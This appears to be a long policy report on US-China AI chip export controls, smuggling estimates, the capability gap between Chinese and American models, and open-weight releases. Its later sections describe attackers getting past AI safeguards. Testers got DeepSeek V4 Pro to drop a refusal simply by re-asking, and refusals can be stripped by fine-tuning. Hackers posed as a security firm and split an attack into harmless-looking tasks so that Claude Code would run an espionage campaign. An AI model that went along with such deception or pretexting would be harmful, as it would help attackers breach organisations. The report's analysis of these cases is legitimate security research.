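Under the Chinese rules, a Japanese factory that used ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium in a $100 magnet would have needed Beijing's permission to sell the magnet to Germany. Beijing would have reviewed applications case by case from buyers who wanted rare earths to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses.

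Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce within weeks. China suspended the October rules, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule after it had been in force for six weeks. On November 5, 2026, BIS extended its suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS can bring the rule back without further notice. China extended its pause by two months, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, so both sets of rules are due to return on about the same day. China's ban on the three minerals is on hold until January 27, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported a similar pause in export controls on 16 American organisations. The truce does not cover the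 licences that China has required for seven other rare earths since April 2025.

During those six weeks, the Affiliates Rule helped cause a crisis in Europe, and Dutch and German companies bore much of the cost. The rule applied to Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because it belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. American officials had told The Hague in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. At the end of September, the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions. It said it feared losing Nexperia's technology and denied acting under American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where the company finishes most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China began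 to allow the exports again.

The November 2026 rule on remote access may lead to another round of retaliation. China's commerce ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. It had announced none by November 24, when it extended the pause on its mineral ban. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, as saying that Beijing was being patient and had "many options". China has a lot at stake. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* cites analysts who expected Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind.

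China's retaliation is the clearest drawback of wider American rules so far. It led the US government to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which has been on hold for more than a year. The chip controls have mostly survived, probably because Washington values them more than the Affiliates Rule and because China's strongest form of retaliation also hurts countries it wants to keep on good terms with.

### The countries in between

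Malaysia does a lot of business with both the United States and China and has little quarrel with either. In July 2025, shortly after reports that Washington was preparing chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to send American AI chips out of or through the country. Companies must notify it at least 30 days in advance. The permits help against smuggling, because American officials cannot inspect Malaysian ports, but they do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Malaysia.

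Sixteen months later BIS still put Malaysia on its list of five countries that need a licence for advanced chips, though Malaysia's cooperation will count in its favour when BIS considers each application. Other governments may conclude that cooperating early benefits them less than they hoped.

The new rule also affects closer partners. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli companies that design advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" designers because Israel is not in an eligible country group. The law firm expects immediate disruption for companies that BIS has not already approved.

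Many governments were trying to rely less on American AI before the June shutdown. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In August 2025 South Korea chose five groups of companies to compete to build a national AI model. A month later Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. The backers of these projects have several motives, including jobs, language and privacy. The shutdown gave them a better one, since a hospital that runs a Korean or Swiss model on its own servers will not lose it because of a letter from Washington.

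But these models are much smaller or less capable than the best American ones. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. The projects also depend on American hardware. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips. Europe's gigafactories will probably buy most of their chips from Nvidia too, and BIS's remote-access rule would then apply to them.

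## How much have the chip controls slowed AI development in China?

The chip controls have cost American companies sales and brought retaliation from China. The US government accepted these consequences because it wanted Chinese developers to have less computing power, and so weaker models. By late 2026, Chinese developers had far less computing power than their American rivals, and their best models were roughly half a year behind. It is harder to say how much of that gap comes from the controls, partly because smugglers and foreign data centres have still given Chinese companies access to a great many American chips.

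### How many chips have smugglers moved?

All figures for chip smuggling into China are estimates based on the cases that came to light. The most thorough estimate is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), which put the total smuggled through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and roughly as much as the American laboratory xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

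Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. One starts outside China, with chips diverted to smugglers. The researchers collected court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. They lowered that figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

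The other method starts inside China, where selling the chips is legal and traders offer them fairly openly. The researchers assumed that about 40 to 150 sellers were active in 2024 and that each sold 200 to 12,000 chips that year. They added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a trader. This method gave a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25%, based partly on how often investigators uncover tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The total would be under 190,000 if those cases were 80% of all smuggling, and 1.5 million if they were 10%. Those totals are close to the ends of Epoch AI's range for this method, so a better estimate of the detection rate would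 narrow the range more than another indictment would.

Epoch AI then combined the two results into a range narrower than either of the originals. The combined range is probably too narrow, because both methods use some of the same cases.

Two other estimates were lower. CNAS, an American think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled the resale market in much the same way as CNAS. The estimates also change a lot with each new smuggling case.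 ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro.

Customs records offer a check that doesn't depend on a guess about detection. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade figures seldom match, and one may record a server by where it was made and the other by where it was shipped from. But it is large and in the direction smuggling would produce.

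Smaller smuggling cases are easier to document, but they add up to very little. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into larger contracts. If the estimates of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are right, most of the chips moved in a few very large operations.

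### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One involves Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor, with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China. The indictment describes a front company that ordered servers it had no room to store or use, and brokers who sent most of them on to China. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculated that the front company provided 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025.

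When a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, allegedly helped set up dummies in their place. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three defendants. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

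The guilty plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how many chips arrived. The indictment gives a firm figure only for shipments in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion got through.

The evidence about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in the servers at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treated the missing 50,000 as an allegation of diversion, but its model allows for the possibility that none went to China, since they could be in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. C4ADS traced the company's ownership through a network of shareholders who may have ties to China, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show where the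 chips are. If the missing chips were found in storage, Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions would shrink by about two fifths.

Catching such schemes takes staff and money. CNAS estimated that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made about $140 million in profit, more than twice BIS's annual spending on export enforcement at the time.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies have?

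At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese share had fallen over time because American companies were buying faster. The 5% figure includes Huawei's chips but leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

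Epoch AI's newer figure, about 10% in October 2026, counts the computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, whoever owns it. It relies on customs records, which may include some smuggled servers because Chinese importers have little reason to hide them from their own government. The increase from the earlier figure therefore doesn't mean that China doubled its share in ten months.

ChinaTalk tried to add up everything that Chinese companies could use in early 2026, including what they rented.

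| Where the computing power came from | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

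The total was about an eighth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. A colleague, working separately, started from how much computing power China would need to train and run its models and also reached about 2.8 million. He warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

On these figures, smuggled and rented chips together made up slightly more than half of the total. The United States had banned the smuggled chips but barely restricted rentals until November 2026, so the controls probably had a smaller effect than a count of Chinese-held chips would suggest.

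Renting is the hardest part to measure because cloud companies don't reveal who their customers are. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies were renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower number is the sum of the deals that journalists have reported. The higher number is an upper limit, calculated by subtracting what American laboratories use from everything available to rent. King thought the true number was probably near the low end, and ChinaTalk's figure of about a million is consistent with that.

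Chinese companies have openly signed large contracts to use chips abroad. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 34,000 H100-equivalents, or 45 times the limit that BIS set for a single data centre eleven months later. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts that run for five to seven years. Carnegie reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. Distance therefore can't be a serious obstacle, though ChinaTalk doubted that chips so far away would be much use for training large models, because data takes time to travel between them and China.

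### How many chips can Huawei make?

Once Chinese companies can no longer rent or smuggle enough chips, they will depend on domestic ones, mostly from Huawei. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its latest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 chips and Nvidia 23 million, so Nvidia would produce as much computing power in two weeks as Huawei does in a year.

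Estimates from the Institute for Progress are lower still. The institute puts Huawei's 2026 output of advanced AI computing power at 1% to 2% of America's, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another American think tank.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, because the foreign companies that make nearly all of it may not sell it to China. Epoch AI thinks Huawei got around this in 2026 in several ways:

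- It put slower memory of a kind that Chinese companies can make in bulk into about 750,000 chips, which are designed for the stage of a chatbot's work where memory speed matters least.
- It used up a stockpile of Samsung memory bought before the rules tightened, along with smuggled memory, in about 430,000 older chips.
- It had enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips, and enough newly smuggled memory for about 80,000 more.

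Even chips that count as Chinese depend partly on foreign parts. Some of Huawei's 2025 chips used processors made by TSMC in Taiwan.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much usable memory as China makes would raise that share to only about 11% in 2028.

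Chinese developers describe the shortage of computing power as a daily problem. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes 2026 visits to Moonshot and other Beijing companies, which left its writer thinking that the shortage was holding Chinese AI back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese industry. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, it admitted that it didn't have enough chips to offer the strongest version to most customers.

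### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers usually express the gap in months. They find an older American model that performs about as well as the newest Chinese one and count how long ago it came out. In April, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

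CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is two points higher. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit thousands of right and wrong answers. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

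In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed about as well as models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which reduces the concern that, as part of the Commerce Department, it might favour American companies. The difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's seems to come from the tests each used. On a well-known mathematics competition, V4 got 97% of the problems right and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a private set of software tasks that no developer could have trained on, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

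Chinese newspapers can report a much smaller gap because a gap in percentage points depends heavily on the test, and almost every good model gets nearly full marks on an easy one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, the lowest on record.

| Date | Who estimated the gap | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 |
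| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Mid-2026 | UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| July 2026 | Zvi Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) gives DeepSeek's estimate for itself, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives the British one. The British institute compared the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, with the best closed models, which are American. It had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure Chinese developers were catching up.

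Later measurements don't show that trend continuing. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but dropped to ninth by September as American companies released new models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), the source of the Epoch AI figure for November, also reported that the gap could grow to nine months. On one index, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

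These numbers best fit a gap of about six months through 2026, give or take two, with no clear trend. But the gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. Mowshowitz said in July that "the months are denser now", because American models were improving faster than before.

### Did the controls cause the gap?

Researchers cannot observe how AI would have developed in China if its companies could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they wanted, so they have to separate the effect of the controls from at least four other factors.

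Chinese AI companies would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls, because they have less money. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the six leading Chinese companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did together.

The Chinese government also restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the United States allowed sales of it again in July 2025. Since then, Chinese data centres have lacked some chips because of Beijing's decisions.

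Developers everywhere keep finding ways to get more out of each chip, and a shortage gives them more reason to look. DeepSeek V4 can read very long documents with a fraction of the computing power that V3 needed. Such progress would make the controls look ineffective even if they had cut China's chip supply as planned.

Distillation may also make the controls look less effective than they are. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report by House committees, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The committees favour stricter controls, so they have a reason to make this claim. If they are right, however, the gap without distillation would be wider than the six months that testers measure.

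### The case that the controls preserved a lead

When DeepSeek's V4 came out, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the controls had helped the United States get its lead of about seven months, and that V4 showed how dependent DeepSeek still was on American technology. US officials said that DeepSeek had trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's technical report didn't mention which chips it had used, although its report on V3 had. McGuire expected that closing the remaining loopholes would widen the lead to years. He had already argued for keeping the controls when President Trump approved sales of the H200 to China in December 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he wrote that Huawei couldn't catch up with Nvidia.

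The evidence on computing power supports him more strongly than the evidence on models. Chinese companies pay smugglers' prices, sign long contracts in Malaysia and Japan, and turn customers away. They would be unlikely to do this if they could get enough chips at home. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, which delayed the model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

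Mowshowitz's assessment of Kimi K3 fits too. He judged that Moonshot was closer to the American laboratories in post-training than in pretraining, which takes more computing power. Developers who were short of chips but good at everything else would produce that pattern, but so would developers who distilled American models, since distillation mostly helps with post-training.

McGuire's forecast of a lead measured in years is much less certain. By his own account, Chinese laboratories are largely keeping pace with American ones in making algorithms more efficient, and a model's quality has never depended on computing power alone.

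### The case that the controls helped Huawei

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a market it could not have won by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's H200 shipments to China were stalled. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Every sale helps fund Huawei's next chip and adds a customer who reports faults in its software.

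Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, observed in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips seemed to spread faster as American controls tightened, and that more developers were adapting their models to these chips. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly because Beijing told it to. That would have been an unusual choice in 2024. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had used Chinese chips for training.

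The Institute for Progress (IFP) disputes this. It thinks Beijing would have created customers for Huawei anyway, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. It also points out that Huawei's sales are limited by supply rather than demand. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, keeping Nvidia out of China raises Huawei's prices and profits but doesn't, in the short run, increase the number of chips China has.

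The supply argument seems right for the next few years, but it depends on different controls from those critics usually attack. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends buyers to Huawei, while the bans on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how many it can serve. An American government could in theory drop the chip ban and keep the other two, as companies such as Nvidia would like. But Chinese developers would then get far more computing power immediately, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

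The critics have a stronger case about the 2030s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, because Chinese production is growing quickly. The extra sales since 2022 have helped pay for Huawei's part in that growth. But China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before October 2022, and nobody has shown how much the controls sped up the industry's growth.

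### What would separate the two explanations?

The clearest test of the controls' effect on supply will come in 2027, when Huawei should have used up its foreign memory. If its output stays near 1% of Nvidia's, the controls on memory and chipmaking machines are working. If it makes several times more than that with Chinese parts, China is becoming able to supply itself earlier than the controls' defenders expected.

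A second test would require Beijing to let in large numbers of H200s. If Huawei still sold everything it made, the ban on American chips could not have been helping it much. If its customers switched to Nvidia, that would support the critics who say the ban has helped Huawei. The approvals of early 2026 might have provided this test if the sales had continued.

The rule on remote access may provide more evidence about models, because some Chinese laboratories rely on foreign data centres far more than others. If the laboratories that rented most abroad fall further behind after the February 2027 licence deadline while the others keep pace, a shortage of computing power is the likely reason. One late release, like that of Zhipu's next model, is not enough evidence. Ahmed linked that delay to the new limits on renting, but better defences against distillation could also explain it.

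Better data on who rents computing power would make these estimates easier. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say. BIS could soon have a better estimate than any of those above if it asks chip sellers for the customer records they must now collect.

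## What can be done about models anyone can download, and about attackers abroad who use AI?

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers of its own service on July 16, 2026, and announced that it would publish the weights by July 27. Until the weights were public, Moonshot could have stopped a hacker by closing an account, as Anthropic does with Claude. After that, no one, including the Chinese government, could stop a hacker that way.

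### Why nobody can recall a published model

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, filter out dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that the company permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights, because people can copy them, share them and run them on private machines.

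Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard is part of the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model. But anyone who has the weights can remove most of the refusals by training the model a little more on examples in which it complies. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without any further training, by asking again a few times.

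Honest users also benefit because they can keep a downloaded model permanently, and a hospital that runs its own copy can keep patient records on its own machines.

Running the largest open models does take serious hardware. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes of memory, and an H100 holds 80:

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35

One copy therefore needs about 35 H100s, or 18 if the user compresses each parameter to half a byte. A laptop can't run it, but a criminal group could rent the chips for a few dollars an hour each. Many users don't need their own copy, because cloud companies host open models and sell access to them.

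### What export law leaves out

The Export Administration Regulations mostly exempt published software, meaning software the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. A file on a public website normally qualifies.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, was the first American rule to control exports of model weights. It would have barred companies from sending the weights of models trained with the most computing power to China or Russia, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could have stored them, in data centres that met strict security standards. But the rule exempted open-weight models, so an American company that could not send a model's weights to a customer in Shanghai could still have posted them online for anyone to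 download.

BIS wrote the exemption for published software, so BIS could narrow it. But the US government once controlled published software, and the attempt went badly.

### The fight over encryption

Until 1996 the government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. The rules covered software on a disk but not in a book, so in 1997 PGP's publishers exported the code of a newer version on more than 6,000 printed pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

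Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the requirement before they decided. From January 2000 people could post encryption source code online if they told the government where it was.

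The closest parallel between encryption and AI is that both are available from foreign suppliers. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, so foreign buyers who could not get American products had many alternatives. A ban on publishing American model weights would also leave foreign users with alternatives, because Chinese laboratories publish theirs.

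In other ways AI is easier to control than encryption. One good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, but training a model like Kimi K3 takes thousands of chips, so few organisations can do it and a government can find them. Courts might also protect a model's weights less than the judges in Bernstein's case protected source code. Those judges reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read weights that way. The case for control may be stronger too, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that is good at hacking helps attackers as well as defenders.

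### What Kimi K3 can do for a hacker

On July 23, CAISI (2026) and AISI published results from two tests they ran together on Kimi K3. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the machine. "The Last Ones" requires a model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder gives the exact ExploitBench averages.

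| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model before it | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that the model turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the simulated network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

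The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so a hacker using the public versions would get much less than the 76.2% those models scored. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has released the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model that scored 32.2%.

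Rules that bind only American companies can therefore still help against the hardest attacks. If American developers keep their strongest models behind filters, a hacker who wants to break into a browser cannot get equally good help from Kimi K3. The rules do much less to protect a small company with weak defences, because Kimi K3 can, according to CAISI and AISI, attack a weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in.

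One success in ten sounds poor, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90

AISI estimated that one full attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. These figures overstate the danger, because the simulated network has no defenders and a failed attempt sets off no alarm. Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate well, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

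### One campaign and what followed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

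The hackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing a client's defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude scanned a target's network, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit one, which took between one and four hours. A person then spent up to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, copied databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. It also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

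Over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts it found, warned victims and passed information to the authorities. It then improved its filters. A company can do little more than that. Anthropic could not recover the stolen data or see what the group did with other models.

The US government could have indicted the hackers or put sanctions on them, but by early December 2026 it had not publicly done either over this campaign. One reason may be that it is hard to prove who was responsible. Security researchers criticised Anthropic for not publishing technical evidence that others could check, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

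Older cases, which did not involve AI, suggest that charges would have changed little. In March 2025 prosecutors charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two officials, over years of hacking for China's security services. None was in American custody, according to *US charges Chinese hackers* (Lyngaas, 2025). China does not extradite its citizens, so the defendants can avoid arrest by staying out of countries that would hand them over.

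The government can do more when the hackers depend on something within its reach. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate*, reported that the seizure disabled both. A company in Nanjing had allegedly run them for China's Ministry of State Security. QTRouter sent attacks through infected devices near the victim, so they seemed to come from local users. The same method would get around an AI company's country blocks. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, the department later corrected its announcement to say that the hackers had targeted the government agencies it named but breached only some of them.

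The Treasury also sanctioned a group of Iran-linked hackers that month over breaches of American infrastructure (The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026)). Sanctions freeze a person's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them, including selling them an AI subscription. But they have little effect on a hacker who subscribes under a false name with a stolen card.

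Criminals who travel are easier to catch. Police in Morocco arrested Sébastien Raoult, a French member of the data-theft group ShinyHunters, in 2022. Morocco extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates have since used Claude. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that they stole an AI access key from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing accounts was harder in this case because the requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer. By the time of that report, the method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated, partly because anyone can download free software that organises an attack in much the same way.

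### Do attackers use Chinese models?

Closing Anthropic accounts would do little if most attackers used Chinese models. One may have been used in October 2026, when hackers got into the internet-connected refrigerator controllers of about 700 French supermarkets and made the refrigerators defrost until the food spoiled. The attack also hit France's public blood bank. France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the attack, "That was a Chinese model," at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, on November 12, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*.

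Bessent gave no public evidence, as a Chinese professor pointed out in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*, a response in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent may have had classified information. As quoted in the Chinese-language World Journal, the French prosecutor mentioned the attackers' use of Persian and of internet addresses in Iran, but no AI model.

Public evidence about Iranian hackers points, if anything, to their using American models. OpenAI closed the accounts of an Iranian group in October 2024 after it used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment. The security firm Recorded Future has since found signs that the group set up a tool for using many AI models through one interface. It has also seen servers probably linked to the group communicating with servers that host Claude. Sabin (2026) adds in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered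 disruption* that the firm has not connected the group's servers to the refrigerator attacks or established that AI played any part in them. French officials blame the attacks on a unit to which the group probably belongs, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026).

AI could have helped. The security company Claroty told Sabin that it had used AI to repeat six months of its own research on the same brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6.

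Bessent's claim is wrong about AI-based attacks in general, because many of the documented ones used American models. Besides the Chinese campaign of 2025, Anthropic found that suspected Russian spies were using Claude to steal from Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A contractor for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design surveillance software, according to The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026).

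But that list can't show what share of attackers use American models. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what happens on their own servers, and they publish reports about it. Nobody has a similar record for a copy of Kimi K3 on a rented server in another country. So the documented cases would mostly involve American models even if most hackers had already switched to Chinese ones. Bessent's complaint that Chinese models lack guardrails is better supported, given how Kimi K3 behaved in testing.

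### Delay, chips and repairs

Washington can still delay the release of American open-weight models. Until a company posts the weights, they are unpublished, so BIS could send the company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The company could argue that the regulations have long allowed people to publish, and might win. A delay would give defenders time to prepare, but only for the release of American models.

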